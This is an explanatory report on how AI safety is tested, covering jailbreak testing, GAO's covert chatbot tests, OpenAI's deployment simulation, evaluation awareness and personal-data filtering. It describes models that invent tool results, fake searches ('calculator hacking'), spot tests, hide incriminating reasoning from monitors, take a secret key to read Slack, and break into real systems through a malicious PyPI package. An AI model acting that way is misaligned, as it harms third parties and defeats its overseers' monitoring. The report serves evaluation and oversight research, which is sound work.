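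The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how long its experts need to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a class of forbidden requests. Hours of expert work are easier to interpret than a success rate per message. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute compared two models released six months apart and found that the time needed for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. But the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and once someone has found one, other people may be able to use it without repeating that work.

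By late 2026, some outside assessors were working inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organizations write their own reports within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

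This access could let assessors learn things that outside red teamers cannot. Someone with only a chatbot account can show that a model fails, but cannot see whether staff already knew, how the developer trained the model, or which warnings its monitors raised. The restrictions matter most when an assessor finds something embarrassing. A company protects the public when it redacts the details of a working attack, but it would be protecting itself if it also redacted how often the attack worked. A delay can be reasonable while engineers repair a flaw, but if it lasts until after a launch, customers will choose a product without knowing what the assessor found. Assessors can help readers by stating how much the company removed and whether the removals affect their conclusions.

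### Public trackers and rankings

System cards mostly compare a company's models with its own earlier ones, so people choosing between companies need the same test run on every company's models. Gray Swan's tracker had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks by early December 2026. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

One of its benchmarks measures how often jailbreaks obtain help with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chances of at least one success would be about 19% and 59% over 15 attempts, and about 76% and almost 100% over 100 attempts. The single-attempt figures might matter to a customer worried about casual misuse, while the 100-attempt figures are more relevant to one worried about a determined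 group.

On 1 December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index, which combines results from five tests into one score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that four of the tests are public and that the firm built the fifth to check whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on refusals.

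The choice of weights can determine which model ranks first. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while another refuses 92% and answers 96%. With equal weights, the second model scores higher, 94 to 89.5. If refusing harmful requests counts four times as much as answering harmless ones, the first scores higher, 95.2 to 92.8. A hospital and a toy company might sensibly prefer different models.

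The index deliberately covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy because the right answer in those areas depends more on judgement or context. A model could therefore rank highly and still reveal personal data. The industry partners that helped the firm identify which harms to cover include Nvidia and Microsoft, which develop models themselves, so companies with an interest in the rankings influenced what the index would measure.

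Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services. It runs models with downloadable weights on its own machines, without separate safety filters, since a motivated attacker could do the same. This is a fair way to compare what attackers face, but it does not isolate how well each model was trained, because a closed model may get credit for a refusal that came from a filter.

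### The US government's covert tests of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested chatbots by using them as an attacker would. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, describes the work. The investigators chose the four most-used platforms as of April 2026: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to one about attacking the power grid to damage the economy. They tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

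*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the tests, reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. The prewritten prompts they tried first, from research organisations and academic studies, failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each new prompt on the platform's previous answers. They planned to stop a test after 24 working hours without a usable result, but every platform produced one in less than 12.

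The safeguards on all four platforms responded at some point by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with what GAO calls common techniques. The prewritten prompts alone had not defeated the safeguards on any of the platforms, so a test limited to those prompts would have missed these failures.

GAO checked the resulting information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged it sufficient in all four cases to plan and carry out an attack. An attack might still have failed. Brinsa reports that the investigators built no device and could not safely verify every step. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets.

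GAO acknowledges that the platforms' information was not new, but the platforms assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The four tests cannot establish how much time the chatbots saved, because every investigator had a chatbot. To measure that, GAO would have needed a comparison group working on the same task with only a search engine.

Four tests are enough to disprove a claim that any of these platforms reliably stopped determined users in spring 2026, but they are much weaker evidence of how often such users would succeed. If the tests were independent and investigators had a 47% chance of success in each, they would succeed in all four about one time in 20. At the usual 95% confidence level, the results therefore rule out only success rates below 47%. For any single platform, one success in one test rules out only rates below 5%. The results also can't be used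 to rank the companies, because GAO withheld which platform produced which result and no platform faced both scenarios.

The companies did not dispute the basic finding. According to Mascaro, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful content but told GAO it could not verify the results. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies said they had since improved their safeguards. Only repeating the tests on newer models would show whether those changes worked.

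According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policy, which gives a safe completion rate of about 99%. GAO's judgement can still be right, because GAO asked whether the information from a whole test would let someone carry out a plan. Three bad responses may be enough for that, and a series of acceptable responses can also be dangerous in combination.

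A larger outside test found more frequent failures, but used a looser standard. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested 10 chatbots in late 2025 through accounts registered to 13-year-olds. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, they collected more than 700 responses to users who appeared to be planning violence. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of cases and discouraged violence in 12%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Assistance could include a campus map, which would be harmless in most conversations but not after a question about school violence.

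This test collected hundreds of responses, so it could compare chatbots in a way that GAO's could not. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. If each chatbot gave about the same number of responses, the other nine discouraged violence about 5% of the time on average.

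## Whether tests before release predict behaviour after it

A successful attack proves that a model can misbehave, but a developer deciding whether to release it also needs to know how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Tests can mislead for three reasons. First, they may cover too little, because testers write prompts for the failures they expect. Testers missed the flattery that made OpenAI withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025 for this reason. Second, test prompts may differ from those in real use, as they do in the difficult sets that developers build from earlier failures. Third, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Researchers call the ability or tendency to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

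In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid all three problems by replaying real conversations through a model that OpenAI, where they work, had not yet released. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation.

### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave when it replaces GPT-5.2. The method has five steps:

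1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in a setting made to resemble ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count how often the grader flags it. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000, the forecast for real use is 20 in 100,000.
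5. After the release, they run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the two rates.

When developers test a model by replaying recent user conversations, they don't have to guess which subjects will cause trouble. They can find rarer failures by replaying more conversations instead of writing more tests.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply. The researchers automatically removed identifying information. They used only conversations of people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Misbehaviour may be more or less common in the excluded traffic than the measured rates.

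The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, including hate, harassment, sexual content, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern honesty and include inventing the results of a tool, claiming to have finished an unfinished task, and claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking labelled only the last reply in each conversation.

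### The forecasts that OpenAI registered

For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their forecasts, which means that they filed their numbers and their scoring method before looking at the results. They had three hypotheses:

- Simulation would forecast better than simply assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with GPT-5.2.
- Simulation would forecast better than OpenAI's difficult prompts. To turn scores on those prompts into rates for real use, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models.
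- No new kind of misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that the developer did not intend, would appear in real use at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more.

They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. Afterwards they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing with the simulation. Correcting the mistakes made the simulation look worse on both comparisons.

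The table gives a p-value for each comparison. This is the probability of a result at least as favourable to simulation as the one observed, if simulation were no better than the alternative. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

| Forecasts | Against "no change" | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
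| Final, after the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues write that the final result against difficult prompts does not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome. OpenAI could have used only the forecasts of 6 March when deciding whether to release GPT-5.4, and those forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered and does not mention the revision.

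### What it predicted well and badly

The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with the difficult prompts in nine content categories over three changes of model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, making 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 cases and the difficult prompts did so in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in 12 and the difficult prompts in seven.

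The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and simulation was right every time. Three of the five concerned extremism. None of the four models had failed any difficult prompt on that subject, so the prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. In real use, extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A saturated test can miss a change like this, but much of simulation's lead came from this one category. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

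OpenAI reports that the forecasts of actual rates had a median error of 1.5-fold. For a behaviour with an actual rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times more common than others, and any forecast that puts the common and rare ones roughly in order will correlate highly with the actual rates. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the assumption that nothing would change.

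The preregistered comparison with "no change" led to the same conclusion. Simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A few categories strongly affected that average. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
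| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was very accurate, and no one could have made it by looking at GPT-5.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low. The simulation suggested that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled.

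OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, where simulation beat the "no change" forecast in eight. But choosing those categories guarantees that "no change" is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in each one, and nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much. In the other nine, simulation beat "no change" only three times. Simulation would probably have done better overall if GPT-5.4 had differed more from GPT-5.2, and a developer most needs a forecast when a new model is very different.

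The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success, in hindsight. It found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, when the researchers later simulated that model's release. For GPT-5.4, they found nothing new in the real conversations, as they had predicted. That result assumes that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence that it would.

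### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real one or because people start asking for different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The requests were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the setting. The setting caused most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the setting, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

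The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. If they are right, forecasts for the next few releases should be much better. Changes in what people ask are harder to account for. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, so the researchers now think it may be better to replay only the most recent conversations, though even those can't show what people will ask once a model can do something new.

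Comparing forecasts with later rates can miss the grader's errors, because the same grader produces both numbers. If it misses half of all harmful replies, the forecast and the later measured rate will both be half of what they should be, and they can still match. The study measures how well OpenAI can predict its grader's flags, which is useful only if the grader is reliable.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The average error was 2.44-fold, against 1.75-fold with recent private conversations, and forecasts of which of two models would do better were correct 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Outside groups usually can't read a model's private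 reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for misaligned behaviour was 3.1-fold rather than 2.5-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. An independent group could therefore make rough forecasts for several companies' models without anyone's permission, though nobody has checked whether old ChatGPT conversations work as well for other companies' models.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

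To measure evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It recognised 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests. It also classed 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because the user was trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It classed 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, so it showed almost no sign of telling them from real ones.

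The traditional tests, which included mathematics exams and coding exercises, were easy to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned cues such as a request to produce a file called "solution.py". OpenAI notes that many of its own safety tests use real conversations and don't have this problem.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is in one. In tests of misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It may have suspected a test more often without saying so. Mentioning a test also doesn't mean that the model acted differently because of it, although a monitor judged that such statements affected its decisions more often in these tests than in simulated conversations.

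In *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examined whether better simulation can solve the problem. They collected records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and summarised the tasks. They then had another model play the user and imitate the computer's responses while an agent did the same tasks again. When they showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test, most models did worse than chance. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

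The same models could pick out the tests that the institute cared about most, in which an agent helps with AI safety research at a company and has opportunities to sabotage it. The models often explained that the situation was more sensitive and had higher stakes than ordinary work. A more realistic simulation can't remove that clue, because it comes from the task itself. Deployment simulation avoids suspicion partly because ordinary conversations seldom contain such tasks, so it gives little evidence about how a model would handle them.

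The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test, without being asked, in 12.7% of cases when it answered without reasoning first and 17.1% when it reasoned, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident nobody would notice.

Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. The institute later put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra took actions such as trying to insert malicious code into other people's software in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was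 fake, and the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the result is much less worrying than it looks.

### The simulation of GPT-6 Astra

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, because what an agent does next depends on what its tools return. A developer can't run an untested agent on live systems to find out whether it would damage them, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools.

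Williams and colleagues developed this approach on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. When the imitating model had these resources, a judge model comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without them and close to the 50% expected from guessing.

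Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with it and with GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73, a gap too large to be luck. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access key from a running service and used the key to read messages on Slack, the company's chat system.

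The improvement is less certain than it appears from the counts. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the models in the original sessions. The judge mistook Astra's simulated sessions for real ones only 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was less convincing than in the earlier study. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring about expressed suspicion, but it can't rule out suspicion that a model keeps out of its reasoning.

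The monitor also judged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because misbehaviour became harder to see. This is a bigger problem for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work, than for the most destructive actions, which a monitor can usually recognise without the reasoning. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI treats the result as a sign of the risk inside the company and warns that outside use is different.

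Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days. At the two highest reasoning settings, the model voiced awareness of being in a test in 41.1% and 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because the model voiced this awareness so often and the testing time was so short.

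### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

OpenAI says that its simulations can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that handled 100 million messages a day could produce 500 such failures in that time without the simulations giving a useful estimate of how often they occur. A test that replays a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in ten million.

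Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate the risk of rare failures from smaller samples. A model's replies vary, so a prompt that it refuses once may get a dangerous answer on the thousandth try. The researchers therefore estimated each prompt's probability of getting a dangerous answer, rather than recording only whether it got one. Larger samples usually include a prompt with a higher probability, and the researchers found that the highest probability rises with sample size in a regular pattern. If *p* is the highest probability in a sample, −ln *p* shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

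Here is an example with invented numbers. Testers try 1,000 prompts and find that the worst one in 100 typically has a failure probability of 0.01%, and the worst one in 1,000 has 0.1%. The value of −ln *p* has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a factor of 0.75. They apply the same factor twice more:

| Number of prompts | −ln *p* | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
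| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Even if the testers saw no harmful replies, they can now expect that among 100,000 prompts, one will produce a harmful reply about once in 50 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but with a forecast of 1%, the true risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The method fits its line to only the ten riskiest prompts, so a few unusual ones can distort the forecast. It also assumes that later prompts will be of the same kind as those in the test, but real attackers change their prompts when earlier ones fail.

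Estimating a tiny probability can take thousands of replies to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful reply to 74.0% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

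To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal signals to make harmful replies more common, then corrected for the change. If a particular harmful reply is 1,000 times likelier from the altered model than from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. With 500 replies from the original model, they would have seen no failures about 95% of the time. The method requires access to a model's inner workings, so the developer of a closed model can use it but its customers can't. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be of little use for another.

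### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during hacking exercises of a kind the company regularly runs before a release. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target computer. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's exercises left the connection open.

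Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The other two incidents involved an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

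Anthropic's pre-release testing had not shown that its models would go this far. Earlier system cards had described milder cases of the same recklessness and the same habit of interpreting evidence to justify carrying on. But Anthropic had never tested them on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 records of exercises in which a model might have reached the internet. That is about one run in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only a 4% chance of including one. When Anthropic built a simulation with the missing conditions, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The behaviour was rare because the conditions were rare, so a few test runs that included them would have revealed behaviour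 that a much larger test without them might never have found.

The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic doesn't know how far to trust these numbers. The model running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run by the newer models, their reasoning correctly described the environment as fake. In the real incident, Mythos 5 had also repeatedly described its environment as fake, but wrongly. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

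Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for giving up when a task is impossible and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the gap was no bigger than the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now believes that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The two versions probably weren't equally safe, but the tests were too noisy to detect the difference.

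### Harm before the public release

These break-ins took place inside a testing programme, where delaying a public launch offers no protection. METR had warned of this gap in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which argues that pre-release testing suits products such as cars and toys because they mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model, by contrast, can endanger the public as soon as it exists, because thieves might steal its weights, employees might misuse it, or an agent working inside the company might pursue goals that nobody gave it.

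METR accepts that pre-release testing is necessary, but it also wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely. It recommends stronger security, monitoring of internal use, protection for whistleblowers, and public disclosure of the risks from models that a company keeps to itself. METR concedes that secrecy can help security, but it also lets a company expose people to a risk without their knowledge.

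Developers adopted much of this in 2026, largely after things had gone wrong. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing. It put Astra through the "blocking" tests, encrypted the stored versions of the model, and limited its use at first. Monitors now check everything the model does with tools, including during training, and alert people who can stop it. OpenAI paused any work that didn't meet the new rules.

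Anthropic added simulations of the incidents to its pre-release testing and set requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models. It also introduced monitors that halt a training or testing run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Unlike a test before internal use, these monitors can intervene during training.

Monitors can fail for the same reasons as tests. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's stated belief that nothing was real. When the monitor could not see that reasoning, it flagged about half. A newer monitor, built to detect escapes from test environments, caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built it after the incidents, when the company knew what to look for.

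METR is now investigating the incidents itself, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. It can read records from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. While gathering records to give to METR, Anthropic discovered the fourth incident, which it had previously missed.

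## How personal data is removed from training sets

Testing can reveal that a model gives out someone's phone number, but only after the model has learned it. Developers therefore also try to remove personal data from the text before training. OpenAI (2025) says it leaves out some websites, removes duplicate text, and then runs a detection tool over what remains.

### One web page, step by step

OpenAI first filters whole sites, excluding those that mainly collect personal information, such as people-search directories. A village newsletter that names a vet would pass this filter.

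Site owners can also use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away. Most dataset developers who follow these files check them only when crawling. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a Swiss open model, describes a stricter rule. The model's developers applied the January 2025 permissions to text crawled as far back as 2013, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. Only a site's owner can set these permissions, and Marta Quill may not own the newsletter.

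The developer then removes duplicates. A program can find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each page and comparing the fingerprints. To find near copies, it can split each page into overlapping runs of five words, then divide the number of runs that two pages share by the number that appear in either. If two versions of the newsletter share 180 runs out of 200, their overlap is 0.9, and a developer with a threshold of 0.8 would keep only one.

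Models are more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, so removing duplicates helps even when no detector recognises the personal data. It won't remove a phone number that appears on 40 differently worded pages. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *RAT-Bench* that aggressive deduplication can also make a model less useful.

The next step is to detect the personal data. The fastest method is to search for text that matches the shape of an identifier. An email address, for example, is some characters, an @ sign, more characters, a dot and an ending. This doesn't work well for names, which have no fixed shape. A trained detector can find names because it is a small model that labels each word using the words around it. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a detector released for download in April 2026, has eight labels, including private person, private address, account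 number and "secret", which covers passwords.

Finally, the developer deletes what the detector found, masks it with a label, or replaces it with a realistic fake. The table shows what each treatment would do to the newsletter if the trained detector made no mistakes.

| Treatment | Text that remains |
|---|---|
| None | Marta Quill, the only vet in Little Harrow, sells pump part 020-7946-0114. Ring 020 7946 0857 or write to marta.quill@example.org. She named her clinic after Marie Curie. |
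| Excluding the site | Nothing |
| Removing duplicates | One unchanged copy |
| Patterns, then masking | Marta Quill, the only vet in Little Harrow, sells pump part [PHONE]. Ring [PHONE] or write to [EMAIL]. She named her clinic after Marie Curie. |
| Trained detector, then deletion | , the only vet in Little Harrow, sells pump part 020-7946-0114. Ring or write to. She named her clinic after Marie Curie. |
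| Trained detector, then masking | [PERSON], the only vet in Little Harrow, sells pump part 020-7946-0114. Ring [PHONE] or write to [EMAIL]. She named her clinic after Marie Curie. |
| Trained detector, then replacement | Joan Pell, the only vet in Little Harrow, sells pump part 020-7946-0114. Ring 020 7946 0312 or write to joan.pell@example.com. She named her clinic after Marie Curie. |

Pattern matching can remove a harmless part number and miss a vet's name. Deleting identifiers damages the sentences around them, so SK Telecom, a South Korean company, masks them instead, according to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Replacing them with invented ones reads most naturally, but an invented number may belong to a real person. Even with the name removed, a mention of the only vet in Little Harrow would identify that person to any neighbour, unless the developer excludes the whole site.

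### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of the personal data that a detector finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are personal data. If *TP* is the number of correct detections, *FN* the number of missed items and *FP* the number of false alarms, recall is *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*) and precision is *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*).

Suppose a training set contains 10 million phone numbers, and a detector has 95% recall and 90% precision. It finds 9.5 million of the numbers and misses 500,000. Because only 90% of the strings it flags are phone numbers, it also flags about 1.06 million harmless strings, for a total of about 10.56 million. Flagging every string would give perfect recall but remove all the training data.

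Precision on real web text can be far below 90%. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran improved patterns over the Pile, a public training set, and checked samples of the matches by hand. They estimated that 12.6 million of the 16.4 million email matches were real, but only about 278,000 of the 1.28 million North American phone number matches were, a precision of 22%. One false match was 2147483647, a number common in computer code that begins with a Dallas area code. At 22% precision, the detector in the example above would remove about 34 million harmless strings.

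Subramani and colleagues did not measure recall. That would have required many people to read ordinary documents for private data the patterns had missed, which would have exposed the data to those readers.

They also call trained detectors "infeasibly slow" for sets of this size, but that depends on the developer's budget. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) timed Privacy Filter at about six chatbot conversations a second on one graphics chip. At that speed, 5 billion web pages of similar length would take one chip 26 years, or 1,000 chips about ten days. Many university groups can't afford that much computing, but it is a small fraction of what is used to train a large model, which occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Hsu and Berlin's own detector was about ten times faster, but it covers 12 kinds of structured identifier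 and does not cover names.

### How accurate the new detectors are

OpenAI (2026) reports 94.0% precision and 98.0% recall for Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a public set of invented text in six languages. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it on 32 benchmarks and got much lower figures on most of them. These are some of the English-language and mixed results:

| Kind of text | Precision | Recall |
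|---|---|---|
| General text with invented personal details | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| Customer support | 46.2% | 84.1% |
| Financial documents | 63.8% | 49.0% |
| Medical questions | 32.4% | 81.8% |
| Legal questions | 31.4% | 81.4% |

Some of the gap comes from scoring. For its headline figures, OpenAI credited each word fragment the detector labeled correctly, while Uppala counted a detection only if it began and ended at the right character. The medical and legal sets also label only the questioner's details as personal, so masking a doctor's name lowers a detector's precision. OpenAI likewise measured low precision on those sets (41.4%), but further training on a tenth of their examples raised both precision and recall to about 96%. A developer can therefore get good results on text that resembles its training examples, but a web crawl contains many kinds of text.

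OpenAI's tests also show that Privacy Filter depends heavily on nearby clues. When a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before a phone number, the filter found 91.9% of the numbers. It found 57.4% when the phrase came afterwards and 31.8% when there was no phrase. For private addresses, recall was only 41.4% even when the clue came first. The filter could therefore miss most of the addresses in a bare list on a web page, even though its headline recall is 98%.

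Any detector's score depends partly on what the testers count as personal data. Hsu and Berlin relabelled a public test set because it marked sentences such as "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Their detector's output was the same in both cases, but it found 92.3% of social security numbers under the new labels and 23.7% under the old ones. Two developers could therefore both report 95% recall and leave very different information in their data.

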